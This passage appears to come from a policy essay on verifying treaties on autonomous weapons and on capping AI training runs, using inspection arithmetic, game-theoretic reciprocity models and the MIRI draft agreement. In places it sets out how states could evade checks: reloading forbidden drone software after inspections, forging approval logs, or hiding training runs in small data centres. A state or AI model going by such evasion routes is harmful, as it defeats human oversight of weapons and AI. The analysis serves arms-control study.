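where a is the chance of seeing that evidence if the enemy has given up approval and h is the chance if it has not. Say p is 30%, and a drone keeps attacking after the army jams its radio. This happens 90% of the time with a drone that chooses its own targets, but also 60% of the time when an operator chose the target earlier and software guided the last approach. Suspicion rises only to 39%. An army that retaliated on this evidence would be wrong in about six cases out of ten.

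Suppose an army captures a drone with no radio receiver and with software trained to find human figures. If the army has an 80% chance of finding such a drone when the enemy is cheating and a 5% chance when it isn't, its suspicion that the enemy is cheating rises to 87%. These percentages are invented, but they show why physical evidence about a weapon's design could support reciprocity when evidence about a single strike cannot.

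Even a visible human decision may involve little judgement. The Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* reported in 2024, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that some of them had spent about 20 seconds on each target an AI system proposed in Gaza. The Israeli army disputed the magazine's account of how it used the system. In the war with Iran, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day, according to Antena 3, or about one every 86 seconds. An enemy could not tell from the number of strikes how long officers spent on each target, because it would not know how many officers shared the work. If 50 officers worked around the clock, each would have had about 72 minutes per target, but if only five did, each would have had about seven.

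The threat of retaliation would also fail to deter two armies that each expect to fight better with autonomous drones, even if the enemy has them too. They are more likely to want mutual restraint where a machine's mistake could start a war neither wants. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries, and warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. A commander who does so may unintentionally break a promise to keep humans in control.

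Individual units can make the problem worse, as individual soldiers did in Morrow's data on past wars. A missile's software usually comes from headquarters, but small drone units often modify their own equipment, and one could remove an approval step without telling anyone higher up.

### A treaty among the willing

States could avoid the vetoes by negotiating elsewhere, as they did for mines and cluster munitions. They could then make the rules on human control as strict as they liked. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the experts' text, including 66 CCW members. The coalition has named the UN General Assembly as a possible forum, where a majority could open talks that Russia could not stop.

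The states most eager to negotiate a ban on autonomous weapons are not the leading makers of them, so their compliance would prove little. A ban among countries that make no such weapons could still be useful, because the weapons may soon be cheap enough for many more governments, and a country that does not want one today may want one in its next war. Diplomats at the 2021 talks were too dismissive when they warned that such a ban would be of little use, as News' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) reports.

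If a government lacked the political will to comply, a ban would constrain it less than the Mine Ban Treaty constrained Finland, which had destroyed its stockpile of mines. A state that accepted a rule requiring human approval of attacks could keep all its drones and, if war came, remove the requirement from their software in days.

Stigma could reach states outside the treaty in several ways. Israel, South Korea and Turkey export weapons, and their manufacturers would care if 100 states refused to buy a drone that hunted people without human approval. But a manufacturer could add an approval step to the export version and leave it out of the version for its own army. The components, such as cameras, small computers and image-recognition software, also have ordinary uses and are widely available, so it would be hard to single out one supplier equivalent to Textron, the last American maker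 of cluster munitions.

Outside disapproval is especially unlikely to change Russia's conduct. Russia has accepted isolation and sanctions over Ukraine, and losing another UN vote would add little pressure. Israel and the United States depend more on allies, but the allies that matter most to Washington include Britain, Japan and South Korea, which also resisted binding rules. The United States loosened its restrictions on mines and cluster munitions when a large war increased demand for them, and demand for autonomous drones is already high.

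Campaigners' best chance of changing conduct is to stigmatize weapons that target people. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that the UN and the ICRC want to prohibit those weapons, along with weapons whose effects an operator cannot predict. An ICRC expert objected that a weapon aimed at people reduces life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". Most voters could understand that objection without knowing anything about software, and it will move most of them more than a rule on how long an officer must study a screen.

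### Inspecting software

An inspector who watches workers burn nerve agent at a chemical weapons plant knows that it is gone, but a government that removes a forbidden function from a drone can keep a copy of the old software and reinstall it.

Suppose a state promises that every drone will wait for a person's approval, but 1% of its stock carries altered software. An inspector who tests 100 drones chosen at random has a 63% chance of finding at least one:

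1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63

That would be a respectable deterrent if the drones' software stayed the same. But a government can load the approved program before the visit and the forbidden one afterward, which reduces the chance of detection to zero no matter how many drones are tested.

A digital fingerprint could close part of this gap. It is a short code calculated from a program, and it changes if anyone alters even one character. Inspectors could record the approved program's fingerprint and compare it with the fingerprint of the program in a drone captured later. They would still need to trust the chip that reports the fingerprint and be sure that the drone contained no second program. Armies could also keep sealed records of who approved each attack, when, and on what information, and open them after an alleged breach. A state could withhold the record, claim that it was destroyed with the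 drone, or log an approval that nobody gave.

Governments also have a legitimate reason to refuse inspection, because someone who reads a weapon's code may learn how to deceive or disable it. Inspectors can examine a chemical shell without making other shells less effective, but a stolen targeting program could endanger every drone that uses it.

Some features are easier to check. A drone with no receiver cannot get approval after launch, whatever its software does. A limit on range or flying time depends partly on fuel and batteries. Inspectors could also check whether a state reviews new weapons and trains operators, though good paperwork is weak evidence of how its forces behave in battle.

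### The ban on blinding lasers

In October 1995, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted a protocol against blinding laser weapons, before armies had used them widely. The protocol forbids states to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but does not expressly forbid making them. More than 100 states have joined, including Russia, China and the United States, and none is known to have used the banned weapons regularly in war.

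The campaign for the ban may have changed some minds before the protocol was adopted. The Pentagon had several laser programmes in 1995 and at first resisted a prohibition. That year a Chinese company displayed a portable laser that could damage eyes from kilometres away. In September, shortly before the conference that adopted the protocol, the Pentagon announced that it would not use lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, and it soon cancelled a rifle-mounted system. Negotiations and public criticism probably contributed to these decisions. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 2009.

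But states gave up little when they banned these lasers. Armies could still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and blind enemy sensors, and the protocol does not prohibit eye injuries that result incidentally from lawful uses. Blinding soldiers offered only a small advantage over shooting them, and the enemy could easily do the same, leaving both sides with many blind young veterans. Autonomy could offer a much larger advantage, because it could speed up nearly every kind of weapon and replace soldiers who are hard to recruit.

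Breaches of the laser ban are also easier to recognise than breaches of a treaty on military AI would be. An army doctor who suddenly sees dozens of soldiers with burned retinas has good evidence of a banned weapon, but no doctor can tell from an injury whether a person or a program chose the victim.

The laser ban showed that a rule can target what designers intended a weapon to do. Something similar might work for autonomous weapons that target people, since the choice of sensors, test records and sales brochures are all evidence of purpose. The timing is less favourable, because few armies had built their plans around blinding lasers in 1995, while drones with some autonomy are already part of the war in Ukraine. The CCW's record since then is also poor. Its members tightened the rules on mines in 1996 and agreed a protocol on explosive remnants in 2003, but they have not banned another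 weapon.

### Choosing rules that others can check

Proposals for an autonomous weapons treaty contain several kinds of rule, which would not be equally easy to enforce.

| Rule | Evidence available to an outsider | How a breach could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomous weapons that target people | Design, tests, exports and captured weapons | New software turns a vehicle-hunting drone against people |
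| No weapons with unpredictable effects | Test results, repeated strikes on the wrong things | The state keeps its tests secret and calls each strike an accident |
| Limits on where and how long a weapon operates | Strike locations, flying time, wreckage | The state denies that the weapon was autonomous |
| Human judgement over each attack | Orders, training, approval records, witnesses | The state forges approvals or gives officers no time to think |
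| Human control of nuclear launch | Almost none in peacetime | Advice from software becomes a decision in practice |

A ban on weapons that target people would probably influence enemies and foreign buyers more than a general duty to use human judgement would. Its advantage is limited, though, because armies could still kill people with weapons that target objects, such as a drone that hunts trucks and kills their drivers. Governments would have to decide whether a weapon may attack a vehicle when the weapon's sensors show people inside, and a vague answer would repeat the weakness of the 1899 rule on gas projectiles.

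Limits on area and duration could support the ban. If a treaty allowed autonomous attacks only within a declared zone at sea, an autonomous strike on a town would break the rule however the weapon worked, but outsiders would still have to show that the strike was autonomous. A stricter version could avoid that difficulty by forbidding any drone capable of autonomous attack inside towns, even if a person controlled the strike. Armies would give up many useful weapons under such a rule, so the opponents in Geneva would resist it harder.

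A duty of human judgement still has some value, because people inside the state can see things that foreigners cannot. The claims about 20-second approvals in Gaza came from officers, not foreign inspectors. A military lawyer can refuse to approve a system that gives operators no time to exercise judgement, and a national court can demand the records. In a joint call in August 2026, the UN and the ICRC warned that without clear rules, establishing who was responsible for a breach would become harder. A written duty to name the officer responsible for each system would help prosecutors establish this, at least where they are free to investigate the army.

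## Whether a treaty limiting AI training runs would change conduct

Producing one of the most capable AI models requires a training run, a computation that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it performs well. The run takes thousands of specialised chips, weeks or months of work and as much electricity as a small city uses. Developers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Models trained with more FLOP are usually more capable, so a treaty could try to limit what AI can do by capping the size of training runs. No government has signed such a treaty, but researchers have drafted several.

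### What the drafts would require

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed draft. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned that superhuman AI could kill everyone.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
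| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer reports its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The draft also limits hardware. Within 120 days, each member would have to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities under continuous inspection. Members would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI cheaper to train.

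These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest runs of 2025 used more than 10^26. Downs and colleagues would call this a very deep treaty, and by their logic it would need strong enforcement.

The proposed treaty's enforcement would be weakest against its two most important members, the United States and China. At first, they alone would make up the Executive Council, which would run the treaty by consensus. The Council would have to approve any challenge inspection, so either government could block an inspection of its own territory. The Council would also decide whether a member had broken the treaty, so either could block a finding against itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that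 convention's council votes to stop it.

A member could still enforce the treaty alone. The draft allows "protective actions" against anyone trying to build superintelligence, beginning in most cases with sanctions and going as far as cyberattacks, seizure of chips and air strikes on data centres. The other members promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran in 2025 as precedents, but neither country had nuclear weapons. A threat to bomb data centres in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be much less believable, because the United States and China do have them.

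The draft treaty does not specify how many states must ratify it before it takes effect. Its plan requires the United States and China to join and relies on them to draw in or pressure nearly all other states, partly by denying chips to non-members. Scher and colleagues think an American pause alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries perhaps two years before someone else did. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. A government leaving to build more powerful AI would be very unlikely to do that voluntarily.

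An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), proposed a ban on AI systems above an agreed amount of computation, emergency plans, protection for whistleblowers and later negotiations on an agency to enforce the ban. Governments might sign this more readily, but until they agreed on the agency, the ban would have no inspectors, much like the Biological Weapons Convention.

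Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten suggested a milder design in 2025. Companies could exceed a training threshold if they passed audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause. Governments would give up less than under MIRI's ban, but a government institute may hesitate to stop its own country's leading company.

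### The Council of Europe's convention

One binding treaty on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in September 2024. The European Union, Britain and the United States, then under Joe Biden, signed on the first day. China and Russia have not signed.

The convention requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities, or companies working for them, use AI. For example, people must be able to challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights. For other companies, each government may apply the convention's duties directly or choose other measures.

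The convention does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. It has no FLOP limit and no inspectors. A company could therefore carry out the largest training run in history without breaching it. Each party must consider whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that the party itself considers incompatible with human rights.

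### Political will in late 2026

On 8 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. Taken literally, this means that the US government might stop if China did, and a treaty can most easily influence a government in that position. Bessent's explanation may also be a convenient reason for doing what the government wanted to do anyway.

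Donald Trump objected more broadly, saying in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his term for AI, according to VOA. He called the technology "almost completely good" but added that "we have to watch it".

In late September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both governments. Washington said the next exchange would take place "by November", and Beijing said "in November".

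*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that on the eve of the November summit Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel and expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November and reached their unwritten understanding about human control of military decisions. Public accounts of the talks mention no limit on training. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

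A channel for reporting AI incidents could be useful even without a cap on training runs. If an AI system accidentally attacked a Chinese power grid, a call from the American government might prevent a military response. But a promise to make such calls doesn't limit what a government can train.

China's public position is more favourable to international rules but no more specific about training. Xi told Trump that they should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua. In July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, and it has long argued that developing countries should have fair access to the technology. China could hold all these positions without accepting a cap on training runs, and a cap enforced by denying chips to countries outside the treaty would be hard to reconcile with its support for fair access.

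The US and Chinese governments control their companies when it suits them. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes how the United States was using export controls to decide who could use its most advanced models, while China was moving to keep its own best models closed. Officials could use similar powers to enforce a cap on training runs at home, but so far they have used them mainly to deny each other access to their models.

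The companies have asked for something closer to a treaty. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message, according to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026). They asked for the means to slow down together, but the request does not commit any company to slowing down first.

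The agreement the companies did sign commits them to less. In September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI joined Trump in signing a one-page accord stating that they "believe" each company "should" adopt internal controls and audits. A former official who negotiated security agreements with companies argues in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that a government lawyer would strike both words, because nobody could ever show that a company had broken such a promise.

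### What inspectors could see

Large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and power use. The table combines Scher and colleagues' estimates of what outsiders could find with a calculation of how long a hidden site would need to complete a banned run. The calculation assumes that each H100 chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, and runs at the fairly optimistic speed Scher and colleagues use in their examples.

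| H100s at the site | Power (megawatts) | Could outsiders find it? | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 | Yes | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 14 | Probably | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | 0.14 | With difficulty | 4 months | 32 years |

A site with 1,000 AI chips could exceed MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 operations per training run in 12 days, perhaps before anyone noticed the site. It would need about three years to exceed a cap of 10^26 operations. The lower cap would prevent more training runs but be much harder to verify.

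To find the smaller sites, inspectors would have to track the chips. Even very good records might not be enough. Suppose factories have produced the equivalent of 10 million H100s and inspectors can account for 99% of them. The missing 1% is 100,000 chips, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 12 days if somebody gathered them in one place. A single site of that size would be easy to find, but ten sites of 10,000 chips or a hundred of 1,000 would be harder.

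Satellites and electricity meters can locate a data centre but are much worse at showing what it is computing. The same chips can train a new model or run an old one to answer customers' questions. Training requires the chips to exchange far more data with one another, so inspectors could insist on slower cables between them. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun samples of the declared work to check that the results match.

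Devices built into the chips might eventually do this checking remotely. Scher and colleagues expect that devices able to resist a capable government would take another two to five years to develop. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the approach feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice".

#### People instead of devices

According to AI Frontiers, some sceptics argue that a slowdown must wait because governments will refuse monitoring that exposes secrets, and the devices that would protect those secrets are not yet safe from tampering. A government with physical access to a chip might extract its security keys or use a laser to change the data inside it.

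AI Frontiers argues that inspectors could do most of the verification without new technology. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside leading AI companies in each other's countries, where they would question employees and read internal messages, code and records of how chips were used. Companies already keep many of these records for their own use. To find hidden projects, inspectors would compare chip makers' production and sales records with the chips at declared sites, then check satellite images and electricity use.

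Foreign inspectors would be a good safeguard at the companies they know about. It would be difficult to start a large unauthorised run at OpenAI or DeepSeek with an inspector reading the work logs, and any employee who disliked the project could tell the inspector. For secret projects, the proposal depends on chip records, which may be incomplete, especially since China has its own growing chip industry. Military and intelligence data centres are an obvious place to hide a run, and MIRI's draft would give foreign inspectors less access there.

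Inspectors would also learn how to build better models. AI Frontiers replies that spies can already steal most of these secrets. They probably can steal some, but inspectors with legal access to everything would learn more, and faster. The country that was behind would gain more from the exchange, so the country that was ahead would have a reason to refuse.

Research is harder to inspect than training. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies employ roughly 5,000 researchers, so governments could interview many of them and notice if a group disappeared from public view. But Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach to AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that published work on verification could guide evaders.

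The comparison with nuclear arms control also has limits. According to AI Frontiers, American and Soviet inspectors once counted warheads at each other's bases. This was after both governments had decided to reduce their arsenals, and inspection helped each believe that the other was reducing its own. Inspection could do the same for AI, but governments would first have to decide to stop.

### Reciprocity when a lead is valuable

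If one government broke the cap, the other could answer by resuming its own training. Whether this threat deters cheating depends on what a lead is worth. In the earlier model of reciprocity, with T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold for δ, the weight a government gives to the next period, was 0.5. Suppose that a lead in AI raises T to 13. The threshold becomes

(13 − 3) / (13 − 1) = 0.83

A fairly patient government, with a δ of 0.9, can still hold back. But it can tolerate only one period of hidden cheating, because 0.9 is above the threshold and 0.9², or 0.81, is below it. When a lead was worth 5, the same government could tolerate six periods.

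If a period is a year, inspectors would have to find a breach within the first year. The real race may be faster. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said in June 2026 that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. A government that trained in secret for a year could erase that lead.

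The formula also applies only if retaliation takes away the violator's advantage. A trained model fits on a few storage drives, and the violator can keep it after inspectors discover the run. If the model helped the violator build better ones so quickly that no one could catch up, the violator would go on receiving 13 in every period. No amount of patience would then make restraint the better choice, so inspectors would have to stop the run before it finished.

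#### What leaders believe about the danger

All of this treats superintelligence as a prize. Supporters of a cap think it is more likely to be a catastrophe, and a leader who agreed with them would face a different choice. Suppose that a leader puts the chance of disaster at 10% and values a disaster at −100. Breaking the rule alone is then worth

0.9 × 13 + 0.1 × (−100) = 1.7

That is less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so the leader has no reason to cheat a rival who is holding back, even once. If the rival is racing, however, the danger exists whatever the leader does, and on the original payoffs racing (−9.1) is slightly better than being left behind (−10). With these numbers, holding back is the better choice only if the leader thinks there is at least a 41% chance that the rival will too.

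Inspection could supply that confidence. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact does not need trust if each side has enough evidence that the other is also constrained. This is the most hopeful case for a treaty on training, but it requires leaders on both sides to fear the technology. At a 1% chance of disaster, breaking the rule alone is still worth 11.9, so the temptation is nearly as strong as before. Sacks told CBS News that the fear of AI "is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*), and Trump's remarks in Shenzhen do not suggest that he thinks disaster is likely.

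### Control of chips and control of banking

Few companies can make advanced AI chips. Scher and colleagues report that Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the special memory these chips need. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. This concentration gives the United States and its allies something like the power over computing that they have over banking.

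A treaty limiting AI training runs would work well against a country that needs to import chips. A Gulf state that wanted to train a model above the cap would need foreign hardware, and a supplier could refuse to sell it more. Chip makers are easier to supervise than the thousands of banks that apply the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) blacklist.

Cutting off chips punishes a breach more slowly than cutting off dollars. A bank that loses access to dollars is in trouble the same day, but a data centre keeps running after its supplier stops deliveries, and its chips may stay useful for several years. Banks also drop risky customers without a government order because they want to avoid fines, whereas a chip maker earns nothing by refusing a sale, so officials have to keep watching for smuggling.

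#### Who could press the two largest powers

The United States has already used much of this power against China. It restricts sales of its best chips while allowing some others, such as Nvidia's H200, under licence. It does this to stay ahead, whether or not China limits its training runs. To make chips an incentive for keeping a treaty, Washington would have to offer China more of them in return for compliance and withdraw them after a breach. That would strengthen a rival in the hope of restraining it, whereas Bessent was promising more restrictions. The existing controls also give China a reason to build its own supply chain, and each advance it makes weakens any future threat to withhold chips.

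No other country has comparable power over the United States. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could do great damage to American AI companies if all four stopped supplying them, but they depend on American military protection. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. It used export controls on them as a bargaining tool in the 2025 trade dispute and could do so again over AI. But cutting off supplies would also hurt Chinese exporters, and Washington has been looking for other suppliers.

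A treaty led by the United States and China would resemble the Financial Action Task Force, which has trouble blacklisting its own members and their friends. The treaty could probably stop a medium-sized country from training a dangerous model, but the only pressure on either leader to comply would come from the other.

### Why a fixed cap weakens

Researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After t years, a run at the cap therefore achieves what once took

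cap × 3^t

For a cap of 10^25 FLOP, the results are:

| Years after the treaty starts | A run at the cap achieves what once took | Cap needed to keep the original effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| 1 | 3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^27 | 4.1 × 10^22 |

Even if every company complied, the treaty's effect would shrink, because after three years they could build models that would once have required 27 times the permitted computation.

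Lowering the cap each year would preserve its effect but make inspection harder. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s for uninspected clusters would have to fall to about half an H100 after three years, or roughly two to six ordinary personal computers by the comparison in MIRI's *Summary* (2026). No inspectorate could monitor every computer of that size, and few people would want it to.

MIRI's draft treaty bans research on efficiency as well as large training runs, so that the cap would not have to be lowered as methods improved. That would work only if the research ban did, and research is the hardest activity for inspectors to detect. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Companies can also improve results by letting a finished model work longer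 on each problem, which a limit on training does not restrict.

A growing stock of chips also shortens the time for a response. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which two countries stop advancing but keep adding computing power. Each month, a cheater would need less time to reach the old frontier, so the other side would have less time to react. In Gan's example, cooperation can last until month 18.9. The exact month depends on the assumptions, but under almost any of them, a treaty that lets members stockpile chips would face this problem. For that reason, MIRI's draft allows the Council to limit chip production.

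Members would therefore have to keep making decisions long after they had joined. In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, and either the United States or China can block approval. A government that lost interest in the treaty could stay in it, comply with its terms, and block each reduction until the cap no longer mattered. A single state can hold up the talks on autonomous weapons in much the same way.

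Other treaties include ways around such a veto. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority can speed up the reduction of chemicals that the treaty already covers, and the decision binds every party. The United States and China are unlikely to give other countries that power over their AI industries. They might more readily accept a cap that fell by two-thirds each year unless both voted to keep it at its current level. A government that wanted to stop the reductions would have to persuade its rival or give 12 months' notice of withdrawal, and either step would warn the other side.
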